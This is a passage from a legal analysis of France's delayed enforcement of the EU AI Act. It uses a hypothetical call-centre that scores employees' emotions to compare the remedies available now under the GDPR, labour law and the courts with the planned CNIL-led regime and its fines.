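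The previous Ddadue took longer than that. Five months passed between the Assemblée nationale's committee text of 27 November 2024 and the president's signature on 30 April 2025. The second bill had not yet been through a committee in November 2026, so at the same pace it would become law at the end of April 2027 at the earliest, after the first round of the presidential election. Parliament can work faster when a government gives a bill priority, but a text with 52 articles can be delayed at many points.

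After the election, a new government could keep the bill, rewrite it or put other matters first. If the new president dissolved the National Assembly, bills pending there would lapse. The duties for sensitive uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, so a law passed in autumn 2027 would leave the CNIL only weeks to prepare for its largest group of high-risk systems.

### Ireland, Italy and Germany

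Other states have also found it easier to name authorities than to give them powers. In Ireland, a minister could designate the authorities by regulation in 2025 without waiting for an act of parliament. The Irish government published the outline of a broader AI bill in February 2026.

Italy passed a separate AI law, in force since October 2025. It makes the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority and the agency for digital government the notifying authority. The law named the authorities quickly but left many of the detailed powers and penalties to later government decrees.

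Germany was late too, partly because of its early election in 2025. In February 2026, its cabinet approved a bill that gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms, energy and other networks.

France tried to name its authorities and give them powers in the same set of clauses, so that an authority would not need a further law to investigate most cases. But because the two were combined, objections to the rules on penalties also held up the designations. The government could have asked Parliament to name the authorities first and dealt with penalties later, as Italy did, although authorities that could not impose penalties would have had much less influence over companies.

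The European Commission has limited means of speeding up the French law. It would struggle to single out France for infringement proceedings when most member states were still behind schedule in June 2026. The procedure is also slow. The Commission would first need a judgment from the Court of Justice that France had broken EU law, and could ask for financial penalties only in a second case, if France still failed to comply. It can ask for penalties in the first case when a state fails to notify the measures that put a directive into national law, but the AI Act is a regulation.

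## Bringing a case before and after the law is passed

Until Parliament adopts one of the two bills, anyone who wants to stop a banned use of AI in France has to rely on other laws. Suppose a call-centre company with worldwide turnover of €2 billion buys software that scores its French staff's voices for anger, boredom and enthusiasm, and managers use the scores in appraisals.

Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the vendor and the employer. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and list tracking call-centre workers' anger as an example of a banned use. The ban does not cover software that only analyses the text of emails, or software that detects tiredness, which the guidelines treat as a physical state.

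Telling the staff about the software would not exempt it from the ban. Wery (2026) explains in *Intelligence artificielle* that organisations using emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. But that duty applies to permitted uses, such as analysing callers' voices.

The employer is therefore already breaking the law, but no French authority can fine it under the AI Act until Parliament sets the penalties.

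The future law probably cannot punish past conduct either, because the French constitution forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place. The government could argue that the AI Act had already set the maximum fines, but a company would have a strong argument that setting a maximum does not create a penalty. If the employer stopped using the software the day before the French law took effect, it might never pay a fine under the AI Act.

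### What the authorities can do now

The CNIL has the most useful powers today. Recording and scoring a voice involves processing personal data, so the GDPR applies. The employer must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and it can rarely rely on consent because employees are not fully free to refuse.

The CNIL's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)*, a page for the public, links to forms for complaints and whistleblower alerts, and to advice on having an automated decision reviewed. The right to a review would help an employee who lost a bonus because of the software alone, but probably not one whose manager decided after looking at the software's score.

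The CNIL can inspect the call centre, order it to stop the processing and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum here is €80 million. Its fines for monitoring staff have often been far smaller. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for filming employees constantly and using software that measured their inactivity and took screenshots. The law firm DWF (2025) reported that in September 2025 the CNIL fined Samaritaine SAS, which runs a Paris department store, €100,000 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms.

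Data protection law has two weaknesses in this case. First, the employer can argue that its monitoring is proportionate, which would be irrelevant under Article 5 of the AI Act. Second, the GDPR binds only organisations that process personal data or decide how to use it. If the software runs on the employer's own servers and the vendor never handles the recordings, the CNIL can stop this employer but cannot stop the vendor from selling the software to others.

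The DGCCRF can do less, because employees are not consumers. French product safety law, as amended by the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-364* (2024), imposes duties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and others who make products available, but not on an employer that only uses the software. The DGCCRF could still pursue the vendor for misleading marketing, since French rules on misleading practices also protect business customers. A vendor that advertised its product as compliant with the AI Act would risk such a case, but an honest vendor could go on selling a banned product without breaking those rules.

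The authorities in the 2025 scheme have only the powers that other laws give them, although *AI laws and regulation in France*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes them as already designated.

### The courts and the rights bodies

A judge can already find that the employer is breaking Article 5 and order it to stop, without waiting for Parliament to pass the law. In *Muñoz* (2002), the EU Court of Justice held that a company could sue a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on fruit quality. A rival call centre might try the same argument here.

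Employees have a more familiar route in labour law. An employer must consult its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing new technology or tools that monitor them. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had begun using them before the consultation ended. The works council did not have to prove the tools were harmful. But an employer can comply with such an order by completing the consultation, and the council's opinion is not binding. To have the software removed permanently, the staff would have to rely on Article 5, data protection law or the Labour Code's limits on intrusive monitoring.

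A court can award damages but cannot impose the AI Act's administrative fines. Claimants also have to pay for the case and find evidence about software they have never seen, although a judge can order a company to hand over documents before trial.

The third option is a complaint to one of the fundamental rights bodies under Article 77. The law firm Bird & Bird lists the French bodies as the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits, an independent ombudsman. The Défenseur des droits could investigate if, for example, the software gave lower scores to people with a foreign accent. It can demand explanations, make recommendations and submit observations to a court, but it cannot fine the employer. Its right to AI Act documents is of little use until France empowers a market surveillance authority to receive its requests. The delay affects it more than the CNIL and the DGCCRF, which would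 be market surveillance authorities themselves under the planned scheme.

### French cases so far

Legal action over AI has already begun in France under other laws. Bird & Bird knew of no public enforcement action up to 30 June 2025, but listed complaints to the CNIL alleging that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had breached the GDPR. Meta was facing a copyright lawsuit over its training data, and the CNIL planned to question the Chinese company DeepSeek about data protection.

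DWF (2026) reported a Conseil d'État ruling on algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses camera footage automatically. The city of Nice had used such software to detect vehicles that stayed too long outside schools. The Conseil d'État agreed with the CNIL that French law did not authorise this.

In the most prominent case, Paris prosecutors investigating the social network X extended their inquiry to its chatbot, Grok, over Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, and searched X's French offices in February 2026. They relied on criminal law, which can lead to prison sentences as well as fines. This works for conduct that is already a crime, but inferring an employee's boredom, for example, is not a crime in itself.

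None of these actions rested on the AI Act.

### The same case under the planned regime

Once a law is in force, the call-centre case would go to the CNIL, which the 2025 scheme makes solely responsible for enforcing the ban on inferring emotions at work.

An employee, a union or anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach could complain to the CNIL, or to the DGCCRF as single point of contact, which should pass the complaint on. The AI Act gives complainants fewer rights than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, someone who hears nothing from the authority for three months can go to court, whereas the AI Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance. An employee would therefore be better off filing a complaint under both laws.

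The CNIL would next ask the employer and the vendor for documents. If the French law gives it the powers listed in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, it could demand technical information, inspect premises without warning and buy the software under a false identity to test it. These powers matter because the AI Act's own rules on access to training data and source code are for high-risk systems, and a banned use is not formally in that category. The CNIL might not need the code, since a sales brochure that promises to detect bored employees, together with a few test recordings, could be enough evidence.

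Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. In this case, the CNIL would carry out the evaluation. As fundamental rights are at stake, it would also have to inform the relevant rights bodies and cooperate with them.

The employer's best defence would probably be the safety exception. Under the Commission's guidelines, general monitoring of stress at work does not count as a safety reason, so the employer would do better to show that the software detects only fatigue than to argue that it measures stress to prevent burnout.

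If the CNIL found a breach, it would order the employer to stop using the software and the vendor to change or withdraw it, within 15 working days at most. If the problem extended beyond France, the CNIL would also have to inform the Commission and the other member states. If the vendor ignored the order, the CNIL could provisionally ban the product in France.

Other states and the Commission would then have 30 days to object, instead of the usual three months, because the case concerns a banned practice. If there were no objections, the other states would have to take similar measures on their own markets. Otherwise, the Commission would decide whether the French ban was justified. A French case could therefore get the product removed from the whole EU, which no route open today is designed to do.

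The fine is a separate decision. At the CNIL, a sanctions committee separate from the investigators decides on data protection fines after hearing the company, and it would be a natural choice for AI Act fines too. A company can challenge a CNIL fine directly before the Conseil d'État, but it normally has to challenge a DGCCRF fine in an administrative tribunal first. Two companies accused of the same kind of social scoring could therefore end up in different courts. An appeal does not usually suspend a decision, but the company can ask an urgent-applications judge to suspend it.

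### How large the fine could be

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, using the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small firms.

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Maximum with €2 billion turnover | Maximum for a small firm with €5 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €350,000 |
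| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €150,000 |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €50,000 |

The maximum fine for the call-centre company is €140 million, because 7% of its €2 billion turnover is more than €35 million. For a company larger than an SME but with turnover below €500 million, 7% is less than €35 million, so the maximum is €35 million.

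The 2026 amendments extended the lower limits on fines to small mid-caps, companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists capped fines among the benefits for these companies. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A company with €150 million in turnover would risk a fine of up to €10.5 million for a banned practice if it had 700 employees, but up to €35 million if it had 800. A subsidiary of a large group usually doesn't qualify for the lower limits, because the definitions count linked companies together.

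The GDPR has no such reversal. The small firm in the table risks a fine of up to €20 million under data protection law but only €350,000 under the AI Act. The new law therefore gives small employers a clearer ban without a higher maximum fine.

These figures are maximums, and the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional. The CNIL's €40,000 fine in 2024 suggests that a first case against a small employer would lead to a fine far below the maximum.

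### Where the case could fail

Suppose the software also told agents when a caller was upset enough to accept an expensive contract. That could be harmful manipulation, which the scheme assigns to the DGCCRF and Arcom, not the CNIL. French administrative law generally requires a body to forward a misdirected request to the right one, so sending a complaint to the wrong authority should only delay it. A fine from the wrong authority is more serious because a court could annul it.

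A dispute between two authorities is less likely to affect the call-centre staff, because the CNIL alone would enforce this ban. But the CNIL could apply both the AI Act and the GDPR to the same monitoring. The maximum fines under the two laws add up to €220 million, and the company would argue that it was being punished twice.

The Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but collecting a fine from a foreign vendor can be difficult. In 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million under the GDPR, and in 2023 it added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. In the call centre case, the CNIL could at least act against the employer in France.

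If the vendor had built the software on its own general-purpose model, the CNIL could stop this call centre from using the software but would have to ask the AI Office to deal with the product itself.

### Who is harmed by the delay

Lawyers who advise companies often stress the lack of guidance. In JSS's *AI Act* (2026), an interview in a French legal newspaper, the lawyer Alexandra Jouclard argues that a well-meaning company may not know whom to ask or what steps to take, particularly for high-risk systems. She compares this with the early days of the GDPR, when the CNIL gradually developed practical support. Small firms will probably suffer most because they can't easily pay for outside advice. The European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), the French text of the omnibus, also links delays in national governance to a heavier compliance burden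 than expected.

Rights groups are more concerned about the people affected. In November 2026 a broad coalition that included the LDH, France's human rights league, urged EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) is about the wider Digital Omnibus, not the French delay, but the Commission's proposal for that package would amend the GDPR, which the call-centre staff now mainly depend on.

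On the bans, the rights groups have the better case. Companies have had the Commission's guidelines since February 2025, so the call centre has little need for a French regulator to explain that it may not score its employees' anger. The call centre also benefits from the delay, because it avoids the risk of a €140 million fine while its staff have to look for remedies elsewhere.

Jouclard's argument is stronger for high-risk systems. The main duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet complain of a breach, but companies are already designing the products that will have to comply. A start-up that misjudges how the law will apply to its recruitment tool may have to rebuild it.
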